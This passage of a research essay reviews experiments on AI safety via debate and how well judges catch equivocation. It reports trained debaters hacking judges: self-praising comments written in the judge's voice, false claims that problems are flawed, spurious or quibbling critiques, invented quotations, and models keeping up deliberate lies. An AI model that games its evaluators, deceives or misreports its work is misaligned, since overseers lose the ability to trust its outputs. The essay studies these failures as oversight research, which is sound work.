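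In a study by Zheng and colleagues, people and models labelled each answer as helping the witness, harming the witness, neutral or committing the witness to nothing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people was 0.59, while the models' average agreement with them was 0.14. Most models also failed to identify contradictions reliably, though contradictions were rare and people often disagreed about them. Models built to reason at length generally did no better, and were worse at recognising answers that harmed the witness. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and included several small ones, so current models may do better.

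Another option is to ask a model whether it lied in its last message. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a detector that does this and reads the model's internal activity at the point where it answers. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82 across the models. Rewording the question to ask about honesty or truthfulness lowered this to 0.79. The detector might miss a debater that treats each of its statements as true on some reading, even if the whole argument misleads.

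Models told to deceive can often stay consistent with their lies. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), when the instruction to deceive came from the system prompt, about 75% of o1's deceptive answers to a follow-up question were consistent with its first lie, as were about 88% of GPT-4o's. This consistency would not defeat cross-examination, which is meant to hold a debater to one meaning.

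### Honest copies that disagree

Copies of an honest model can disagree with each other, although cross-examination treats conflicting answers as a sign of dishonesty. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested OpenAI models on number sequences that could correctly continue in more than one way. On average, the models' answers were consistent between 67% and 82% of the time, and more capable models were more consistent. Even when a model usually gave the same answer, it often assigned a substantial probability to another one.

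*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023) reports a similar problem with opinions. Copies of one model with the same prompt took different positions, so the researchers repeated each test three times. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), Microsoft's Copilot gave different answers to the same questions in different languages. When researchers pointed out inconsistencies to Google's Gemini, it sometimes defended them by distinguishing between the cases. A judge might struggle to tell whether such a distinction is fair or just an excuse.

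These older results do not show how often current models would disagree about their own words in a debate. But they suggest that the earlier example, which gave each honest copy a 5% chance of a careless answer, may have been optimistic. If each copy gives its usual answer only 82% of the time, independently of the others, a dishonest questioner who asks ten copies has about an 86% chance of finding at least one stray answer, compared with about 40% in the earlier example.

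Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem. Under the same assumptions, the usual answer would be in the majority about 98% of the time, so the judge could usually recognize a stray answer. An even split would still suggest that the debater had not settled on a meaning. But the judge would have more to read, and debate is supposed to keep the judge's task short.

### An opponent who adapts

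Success on these tests may not carry over to a debate, because a benchmark's arguments stay the same however the judge responds, while a debater can try several versions and keep the one most likely to work. Suppose a judge resists 87% of equivocations, about the rate DeepSeek-V3 achieved on LoFa. If a dishonest debater writes 16, each with an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 90%. The real risk would be lower, because a judge who resists one version will often resist similar ones and the debater cannot be sure which to pick. But training gives a debater many more than 16 attempts to learn what the judge misses.

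An adaptive debater can also avoid the signs a detector has learned to look for. A model that does well on LoFa may have learned to flag phrases such as "if we define". A debater trained against it could learn to change the meaning of a term without using such phrases. The detector's LoFa score would then stay the same even as debaters fooled it more often.

Benchmarks also tend to point to where the ambiguity is. In the 2023 test, people saw one ambiguous sentence beside its possible readings. In a debate, the two uses of a word may be several turns apart, among many words whose meanings do not change. If an honest argument contains 20 repeated terms and a detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will raise at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. A dishonest debater could use these false alarms to accuse an honest opponent.

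Isolated tests may also make debate look weaker than it is, because the honest side can adapt too. An honest debater can ask what a word means, quote an earlier use of it, or find evidence that settles the question without arguing about definitions. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use the manipulations and did not study whether training would produce them. Experiments that train both sides are needed to learn which one benefits more from practice.

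## Training debaters to win on a reading task

The first experiments to train debaters used the hidden-story questions described earlier, in which the judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote. In the best-documented experiment, training the debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. But the judge did almost as well after reading arguments from two advisers who never saw each other's, so most of debate's advantage did not depend on the debaters answering each other. This matters for equivocation because a debater has to respond to the opponent's words to expose a double meaning.

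### One speech each

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the earliest of these experiments in a progress update from Anthropic (2023). The debaters were versions of Claude 2, and each wrote a single speech without seeing the other's. Anthropic's earlier attempts had used several rounds, but the models failed to engage with their opponents. The researchers hoped a debater would at least learn to rebut the most obvious objections in advance.

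Anthropic trained the debaters with reinforcement learning, rewarding the speech for the answer the judge preferred in each debate and penalising the other by the same amount. It also trained the judge, using the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that read no speeches stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not make any given judge noticeably more accurate, so the gain seems to have come mainly from training the judge.

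In early runs, before the judge had any training, debaters learned a misleading way to defend wrong answers. They granted that the right answer might seem correct "at first glance", then claimed that the text gave more support to theirs. The judge favored arguments that followed this formula. The problem went away once Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debaters, so a judge can learn to ignore an empty trick if someone can tell it the correct answers. Equivocation would probably be harder to train away, because its wording varies.

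One debate in the update does involve a double meaning, though it comes from the story. A character called Dan offers to find Blote a time-machine factory but takes him to a prison, where people "do time". The debater defending the factory quotes Blote's remark that he has reached "the assembly area". The quotation is genuine, but Dan has fooled Blote. The debater defending the prison guesses what the other side will argue and explains that Dan was pretending.

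A debater can answer an argument in advance if the story makes it predictable, but predicting which word an opponent will use in two senses is much harder. An opponent who gives only one speech also never has to defend a word under attack, so they cannot switch its meaning in the way cross-examination is meant to stop.

### Learning from pairs of speeches

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, each debater wrote an opening speech, read the opponent's, and then wrote one reply at the same time as the opponent. An honest debater could therefore point out an equivocation in the opponent's opening, but could not answer one that the opponent completed in its reply.

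The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Standard GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The researchers kept the judge fixed while training the debaters.

The debaters first learned by imitating 2,574 speeches that people and GPT-4 Turbo had written for earlier debates, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then practised against themselves, using a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, while keeping the model close to where it started. Here, the two responses were speeches defending the same answer at the same point in a debate, and the better speech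 was the one that left the judge more confident in that answer.

To produce the pairs, one debater wrote two versions of its opening, then two versions of its reply in each of the two resulting debates. The judge scored the four complete debates. A reply's score was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, and an opening's score was the average score of the two replies that followed it.

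Ordinary DPO uses only which speech was better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If two speeches have scores r₀ and r₁, the model aims to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of about 80%, and scores of 0.6 and 0.55 give about 59%. The model therefore learns more from speeches that clearly changed the judge's mind.

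This reward does not depend on which answer is correct. An equivocation that raised the judge's confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 would be reinforced as much as a well-chosen quotation that did the same. Only the opponent's reply or the judge's own care could reduce the reward for equivocating.

### What the debaters learned

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only learned by imitation. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Trained consultants also convinced the judge more often, about half the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy with them showed no clear trend.

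Better use of evidence could explain the gain in debates. Training nearly doubled the number of words that debaters quoted from the story. When Khan and colleagues reviewed their own debates about these stories, they traced most wrong verdicts to weak performance by the debater with the correct answer, mainly a poor choice of quotations. Better use of evidence need not reduce equivocation.

The debaters' win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge, while the debaters had learned something more general. The debaters could still be equivocating, since both judges are OpenAI models and could easily miss the same double meaning.

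In an earlier report on the project, the NYU Alignment Research Group checked directly whether debate training produced more honest habits. In theory, a model trained to debate should avoid claims that an opponent could easily refute. The researchers measured the length and accuracy of quotations, asked GPT-4 Turbo to find differences between the models' speeches, and read the transcripts themselves. Debaters trained with DPO used longer and more accurate quotations, but there was no clear sign that they avoided refutable claims. None of the measures was specific to equivocation. Each side also gave only one speech, so opponents had little chance to rebut a misleading claim.

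### Advisers who cannot reply

To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three kinds of consultancy. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser, who defends the wrong answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One adviser for each answer, read separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
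| Double consultancy | Both advisers together, though neither has seen the other's arguments | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who reply to each other | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer added four points, reading the two cases side by side added three, and moving to debate added two. So seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate were gained without either side responding to the other. If one side has a strong quotation and the other has only weak ones, the judge can often choose correctly even if nobody explains what is wrong with the weaker case.

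The last two points may not come from rebuttals either. The advisers in double consultancy had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, so they differed from the debaters in training as well as format. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for debates with one speech per side, in which nobody can reply. The judge was as accurate after these debates as after two-speech ones. In the second half of training, the judge was also more accurate with the one-speech debaters than with pairs of advisers, although it saw the same format in both cases. Training against a competing speech seems to have taught the debaters to present their own case better.

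Replies might matter more on difficult questions. Debate and double consultancy were almost level on easy questions (82.5% and 82.2%), but debate led on hard ones (65.7% to 62.0%). The difference in training could explain this gap too.

Arnesen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the overall result. The debaters may fail to refute each other in any meaningful way, or they may do so without helping the judge. For equivocation, the first would mean that x, the share of equivocations that opponents expose, is low, and the second would mean that a, the share of exposures the judge accepts, is low. The transcripts contain passages that look like refutation, but the researchers found little evidence that these affected the verdicts.

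An adviser who never sees the other side's argument cannot expose an equivocation in it. That adviser may still win by quoting a fact that settles the question, as in the invented story about Marsh. If there is no such fact, the honest side has to rely on refutation, and this experiment provides no evidence that training made refutation more effective.

Co-author Julian Michael discussed the work in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate people, he replied that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point out the manipulation, and added that the judge could also enforce rules of good faith. The results from reading tasks do not yet show that the other debater can do this. Michael also noted that the research had made the supervisor more accurate, but that the real goal was to train more accurate models.

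### "At least a year or two"

Arnesen and colleagues include transcripts of debates on two randomly chosen questions from the original model, the model trained by imitation, and the model trained with DPO. Two questions are too few to show a trend, but the debates on both contain the kind of argument that someone counting equivocations would need to identify.

One question is what a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend, Linda. The possible answers are to marry him forever and to live with him for a while. The debater defending "forever" quotes the man's rehearsed proposal, in which he speaks of "needing a wife for at least a year or two". The debater calls this a long-term commitment.

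| Meaning of "long-term" | Does the quotation support it? | Does it support "forever"? |
|---|---|---|
| A year or two | Yes | No |
| Permanent | No | Yes |

This is the X1/X2 pattern. The argument appears after imitation and again after DPO, so preference training did not remove it here.

The opponent never asks what "long-term" means. After DPO, it falsely objects that the quotation is not in the story, then quotes the same line itself. Its better reply quotes the man admitting that Linda would accept only a "Non-Permanent" marriage. This is strong evidence against "forever", but it doesn't expose the double meaning of "long-term".

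In its opening speech, the same debater also twice falsely accused its opponent of using a quotation "not found in the text", before it had seen anything its opponent had written. If the judge rewards such claims, training could make false accusations more common, including accusations of equivocation.

The other question is how many times Mrs. Perkins runs into a character called Darling. The original model defends "once" by arguing that an accidental encounter is not a "true meeting", even though people usually run into each other by accident. After imitation, it makes a similar point about an encounter that was not "intentional". After DPO, it drops this quibble and instead misreads a quotation, claiming that a scene in which Darling sits down opposite Mrs. Perkins is really between Darling and someone else. A study that counted only quibbles about words would record an improvement, even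 though the debater had replaced one kind of bad argument with another.

Arnesen and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could produce enough debates from each stage to count such arguments properly.

### A newer protocol on the same stories

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used the same set of reading questions to train models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

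Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to the way language models learn. Their results are weak evidence for this, because the prover hardly changed during training. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters and the debates were shallow, so the training may have been too limited. They did not measure obfuscation, and a prover that could not yet break down a claim coherently was unlikely to show whether training encourages subtler tricks.

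### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training debaters is expensive, so researchers sometimes approximate it with best-of-N selection. Khan and colleagues, for example, kept the most persuasive of up to 16 arguments. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment applied this method to each side of a debate separately.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs to solve competition problems and critiques of those programs. A weaker model, acting as the judge, estimated whether each program was correct. For each problem, the researchers collected 50 programs and 50 critiques of each program. They first favoured the critiques that most reduced the judge's confidence in a program, then the programs that held up best against those critiques.

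The strength of the selection depends on how many responses compete. If n responses are drawn at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, the chance of choosing the response ranked r from the bottom is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the top response has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random pick.

On ten programming problems, selecting programs to convince the judge, with no critic, made the proposer win more often but made its programs less accurate. The judge was rewarding programs that looked right. With a critic, the proposer won less often, but more of the selected programs were correct. Letting the proposer write a rebuttal raised accuracy further on these problems but lowered it on a set of formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues also found that a rebuttal helped in reinforcement learning when the judge was weak.

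Most of this benefit came from having a critic at all. Selecting the most damaging critiques and the best rebuttals improved accuracy only slightly more, and the gains were not statistically significant. With only ten problems, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique made little difference except in programming debates with rebuttals. Selecting stronger critiques is the part of the experiment most like training a debater to expose equivocation, and its value remains unclear.

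A critic can win with a false statement. In one example, a program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a line, starting from the middle, the formula gave 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and failed to find a counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic falsely insisted that the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

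Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one end of the line, and crossing from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critic was right that the formula failed but gave the wrong value, and the judge did not notice. A critic might win the same way by alleging a change of meaning that never happened. The instructions in this experiment made false accusations more likely by forbidding the critic to concede that a program was correct.

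Selection starts over with each problem, so it cannot show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge across many problems. Arcadia Alignment says this is an important way real training may differ, and plans to compare its method with full training runs.

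## Reinforcement learning with a critic and a weaker judge

In 2026, two teams trained debaters with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In both experiments, a proposer wrote a solution, a critic argued against it, and another model, usually a less capable one, judged it. The proposers got better at mathematics. The critics learned to object even to correct solutions, and in one experiment some of their objections were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Neither team reports how often the debaters equivocated.

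The proposer in these debates chose its own answer and was never assigned a false one to defend. One model played both proposer and critic and learned from both roles. Guan and Hou relied on stronger models to supply correct labels, but here the debaters' reward came from a judge that made mistakes, as a judge would on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

### A critic that always objects

The smaller experiment used copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, as debaters and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. It used the harder problems in MATH, a public set of competition questions. In short debates, the critic spoke once, after the proposer. In long debates, the proposer then replied to the critique and the critic spoke again. For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer with no critic, rewarding it in one run for convincing the judge and in another for matching the known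 answer.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, proposers that faced a critic became more accurate than one that only had to convince the judge, but less accurate than one that trained on the known answers. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the runs hardly differed, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. The evidence that a critic helps is tentative, because each result comes from a single training run and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the lone proposer.

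While the proposer improved, the Llama judge began to reject far more of the correct solutions after about 50 training steps of long debates. The Qwen judge did the same, but more slowly and less severely. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss this experiment alongside their own, call these attacks spurious critiques.

The rules encouraged misleading objections because the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Conceding that a solution was correct earned nothing, so any objection that sometimes fooled the judge earned more. The critic also spoke last in both formats, so the proposer could not answer its final objection. In long debates, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to call it wrong in the last turn.

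The critic openly contradicted itself and the judge still sided with it, though a more capable judge might not have. This is a bad sign for cross-examination, which relies on the judge to penalise debaters who contradict themselves.

Some of the spurious critiques also come close to equivocation. The critic would complain that a solution was incomplete or not good enough as a proof, and conclude that the judge should reject it. "Inadequate" can mean two things here:

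| Meaning of "inadequate" | True of a short but correct solution? | Does it show that the answer is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Not a complete proof | Yes | No |
| Wrong | No | Yes |

This has the same structure as the X1/X2 argument, but the researchers blamed the critic's forceful language and did not test whether the judge was confusing the two meanings. They were also unsure whether they had given the judge the right criteria, and a judge with vague criteria might reject a short solution for being short.

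The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected many correct solutions, because correct solutions only need to earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and about 3% of wrong ones, for example, a correct solution still earns much more on average. Training in this experiment compared eight attempts at the same problem, so an attempt could be reinforced for scoring higher than the others even if the judge usually rejected it.

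The researchers suggest two fixes. One is to penalise the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. The other is to have both sides make their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer has the last word. But neither side could then answer the other's final statement, which means a debater could save a change of meaning for the end.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

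Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems. Their debaters were copies of a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

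The judge read each debate and voted eight times, independently, on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. Both players could reason before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge saw that reasoning.

To train both roles in one model, the researchers picked one turn of each debate at random, generated several versions of it, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. The model learned only from the chosen turn, so in a two-turn debate about half the training went to writing solutions and half to writing critiques.

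The study compared debate with two kinds of training without a critic. In one, the same judge rewarded the proposer for convincing it. In the other, the reward came from an automatic check against the known answer. This gave a rough upper limit on what better judging could achieve. The debate runs used the known answers only to measure the results.

### Detecting judge hacking

A rising reward does not show whether the proposer is getting better at mathematics or at fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the number of correct ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. Then

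MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. The researchers defined reward hacking as a fall in this number over training. Here are three invented judges, each with 700 correct solutions and 300 wrong ones:

| Invented numbers | Careful judge | Judge hacked by the proposer | Judge hacked by the critic |
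|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions the judge accepts | 630 | 690 | 210 |
| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 100 | 270 | 10 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Judge accuracy | 83% | 72% | 50% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The second judge accepts almost every solution, and its accuracy is as high as 72% only because most of the solutions are correct. Its MCC shows that it now barely distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. MCC also falls when the critic does the hacking, as happened in the Qwen experiment.

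The third judge gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be correct than the second does. The third accepts 30% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones, while the second accepts 99% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. A critic that hacks the judge can therefore do less damage to the proposer's learning than a proposer that hacks the judge. But if the critic eventually wins every debate, the proposer gets no reward whether its solution is correct or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from.

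Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the Google DeepMind experiment. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

### How the 45% figure works

The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.63% with no critic, 74.74% with debate, and 77.30% when the reward came from the known answers. The share of the gap that debate closed is therefore

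(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

Debate produced about 21 more correct answers per thousand problems. The 45% share is sensitive to small errors. The upper figure comes from a single training run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. Using that value would raise the share to about 66%. Using the lower end for debate instead, 73.69%, would reduce it to about 23%.

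Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they note that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy held up after the peak. On a task without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy peaks and training should stop.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would help to separate the two explanations. However, in preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results no better than having no critic, which suggests that a critic that keeps learning does matter. (The best-of-N experiments in the previous section pointed the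 other way.)

The researchers also matched proposers and critics from nearby stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the proposer after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. But win rates would not show a cycle in a single tactic, such as equivocation.

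### What the proposer did without a critic

Debate prevented a kind of judge hacking that appeared in the runs without a critic. In those runs, the proposer learned to write comments praising its own solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

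In one transcript, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague hears that letter 8 has already been typed. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

The proposer's solution gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, because each of the first seven letters may or may not still be in the pile. This count assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the afternoon's order or may already be typed, which makes k + 2 cases. Adding k + 2 over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

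The proposer never defends its assumption. It writes that the critic "can't find flaws", imagines the judge praising its logic, and predicts an "Easy win". The real judge accepts the proposer's answer of 128. In its summary, the judge writes that the secretary types letter 9 last, although in the proposer's argument it is typed first, and misses the discrepancy.

The missing cases are somewhat related to ambiguity, since the proposer assumed one reading of what happens after lunch without saying so. But it kept to that reading throughout, so it did not equivocate. A critic could have exposed the error just by describing an afternoon in which letter 9 arrives late.

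In another transcript, a trained critic did find a decisive error. The proposer was looking for the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that it could not, because the equation behind the bound would then have only one real solution instead of three. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. The critic played its intended role in debate, but the error did not involve a shift in a word's meaning.

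### Word limits

Critiques grew much longer in preliminary runs that did not limit their length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

In the main experiment, different runs had limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the reward fell in proportion to the number of words over the limit. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. The proposer's accuracy nevertheless remained stable.

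This helps explain why the judge did so much worse in the Qwen experiment. The critic also spoke last and had a one-sided reward in the main Google DeepMind debates, so those rules alone don't make the judge perform that badly. The Qwen critic could write much longer critiques, up to 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn, and the Llama judge, with only 8 billion parameters, was probably easier to sway. The two experiments also used different models, problems and prompts, so we can't tell from them how much each factor mattered.

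Short critiques could make equivocation harder to expose. Kenton and colleagues worry that their length limits may stop the critic from explaining subtle flaws. The explanation that Barnes and colleagues proposed for the iceberg debate took about 220 characters, short enough for even the 50-word limit. An argument that gradually changes a term's meaning over several steps could need a much longer explanation. Raising the limits would let the critic explain more, but it would also give the critic more room to bluster.

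### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and asking it to answer in fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. When it could reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had in two-turn debates with the stronger judge.

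The reply helped even though both debaters behaved badly. The critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. In one transcript, the critic urged the judge to examine a calculation but named no error in it, and the proposer's answer did not depend on that calculation. The proposer defended the calculation and called the critique baseless, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

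A reply lets the proposer correct an invented quotation or reject a quibble. It also lets a dishonest proposer equivocate by reinterpreting its own words after learning which step the critic has attacked. Cross-examination would prevent this, but the experiment did not include it. Better judge performance with a reply is therefore weak evidence about how the format would handle equivocation.

It is also unclear whether the judge did worse because it was weak or because it was weaker than the debaters, since turning off its reasoning changed both. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training small models on school arithmetic problems, without any debate. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69). The gap in ability between judge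 and trained model was more weakly correlated with how deeply the judge was fooled (−0.30, with an interval that includes zero).

In one comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over the model it was judging accepted wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to distinguish formally between the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the trained model. The one smaller judge solved about as many problems as the model it judged, so Wang did not really test the situation in the Google DeepMind experiment.

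A simple arithmetic error may be enough to mislead a judge. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the model gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the answer a score of 0.82 and accepted it, although nothing in the solution was ambiguous. Judges make many such errors, and a general measure like MCC does not separate them from any that come from equivocation.

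### Quibbles over wording

The Google DeepMind critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so later. Kenton and colleagues describe two main strategies it developed. One was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. The other was to quibble about ambiguous wording, as in the earlier example of real and complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

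A critic may keep quibbling even if it wins only a few votes. If it concedes that a correct solution is correct, it can expect a reward near 0. If it quibbles instead and wins two of the eight votes, it gets 0.25, so training favours the quibble even though the critic lost the debate.

The "Honest Broker" instruction described in the first section should have prevented this, but training on the reward overrode it. Critics with that prompt ended up quibbling in the same way as critics told never to suggest that a solution was correct.

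The reward also overrode dishonest instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to hide an error and give a wrong answer, it obeyed at first, sometimes clumsily. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Late in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly.

A critic told to mislead the judge was vague and pedantic about the problem statement from the beginning, so the model could already quibble before debate training. Training probably made it more likely to quibble rather than teaching it something new, although nobody reports how often it quibbled before or after.

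One remedy is to let the critic agree without losing reward, but in preliminary debates that allowed draws, results were similar to or worse than those without a critic. The researchers also used the known answers to train a critic separately to persuade the frozen judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A critic could therefore learn to recognise an equivocation and still struggle to convince the judge of it, so *a* would remain low.

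Elasky and colleagues used a simpler remedy for quibbles in programming tasks, a rule to accept any reasonable reading of the problem. The judge's instructions in this experiment don't include such a rule.

The proposer exploited a problem's wording in its own way, by declaring the problem flawed. Without a critic, this was one of several tactics that earned high rewards for wrong answers. Debate removed the worst of the proposer's judge hacking, but the proposer still declared some problems flawed late in training, even though it was told in its prompt that all the questions were solvable. Kenton and colleagues give no counts and partly automated their review of behaviour, so it is unclear whether debate made this tactic rarer.

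### An objection that failed

None of the published transcripts contains the quibble about real and complex numbers. In the closest one, the problem is to find the values of x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio.

If y stands for log₂ x, the terms are y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. In a geometric sequence, the square of the middle term equals the product of its neighbours, so

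(1 + y/2)² = y(2 + y)/3, which simplifies to y² − 4y − 12 = 0.

The proposer found both solutions, y = 6 and y = −2, which give x = 64 and x = 1/4. It wrote that it would apply the rule about the middle term only where the first term was not zero, and would treat zero separately. It then checked the zero case, where x = 1 and the terms are 0, 1 and 2/3, and correctly ruled it out.

The critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself by restricting the rule and then applying it to every y. It also claimed that the proposer had not shown that 64 and 1/4 were the only answers. The first accusation resembles an exposure of equivocation, because the critic alleged that the proposer used one rule in two incompatible ways, but it was false. Zero is not a solution of the equation, and the proposer had checked it anyway. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the proposer's solution.

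Meanwhile, the critic missed an ambiguity that did affect the answer:

| Definition of a geometric sequence | Is 6, 4, 8/3 one? (x = 64) | Is −2, 0, 0 one? (x = 1/4) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ratio, including 0 | Yes | Yes | 64 and 1/4 |
| Any fixed ratio except 0 | Yes | No | 64 |

Some textbooks use the second definition, and a critic looking for a quibble could have argued that the proposer's second answer was wrong under it. But the proposer had openly said that the ratio was 0, and the judge accepted a ratio of 0 as well. The transcript shows one false accusation failing before a judge that could do the algebra, but not how that judge would handle a partly valid quibble or a real equivocation.

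### Why mathematics leaves little room for equivocation

Equivocation is possible in mathematics. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the squares of the solutions to x⁴ = 16. A dishonest proposer could claim that there are four solutions, that each squares to 4, and that the sum is therefore 16. This argument uses "solutions" to mean complex solutions when counting them and real solutions when squaring them.

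| Meaning of "solution" | Number of solutions | Does each have a square of 4? | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 2 | Yes | 8 |
| Complex number | 4 | No, two have a square of −4 | 0 |

Each of the proposer's claims is true on one reading of the problem, but the answer, 16, is wrong on both. A critic could quibble that the problem doesn't specify real or complex solutions, or could expose the equivocation by showing that the proposer counts complex solutions in one step and uses a fact about real ones in the next. A study that recorded both objections as "objections about ambiguity" would fail to distinguish exploiting ambiguity from exposing it.

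The judge can also catch this trick easily by listing the solutions (2, −2, 2i and −2i), squaring them and adding them up, without thinking about the word "solution". Competition problems usually have precise terms and a single answer, and this judge could solve about two thirds of them unaided. In the iceberg debate, a judge who knew little physics could not check the answer by calculating the water level.

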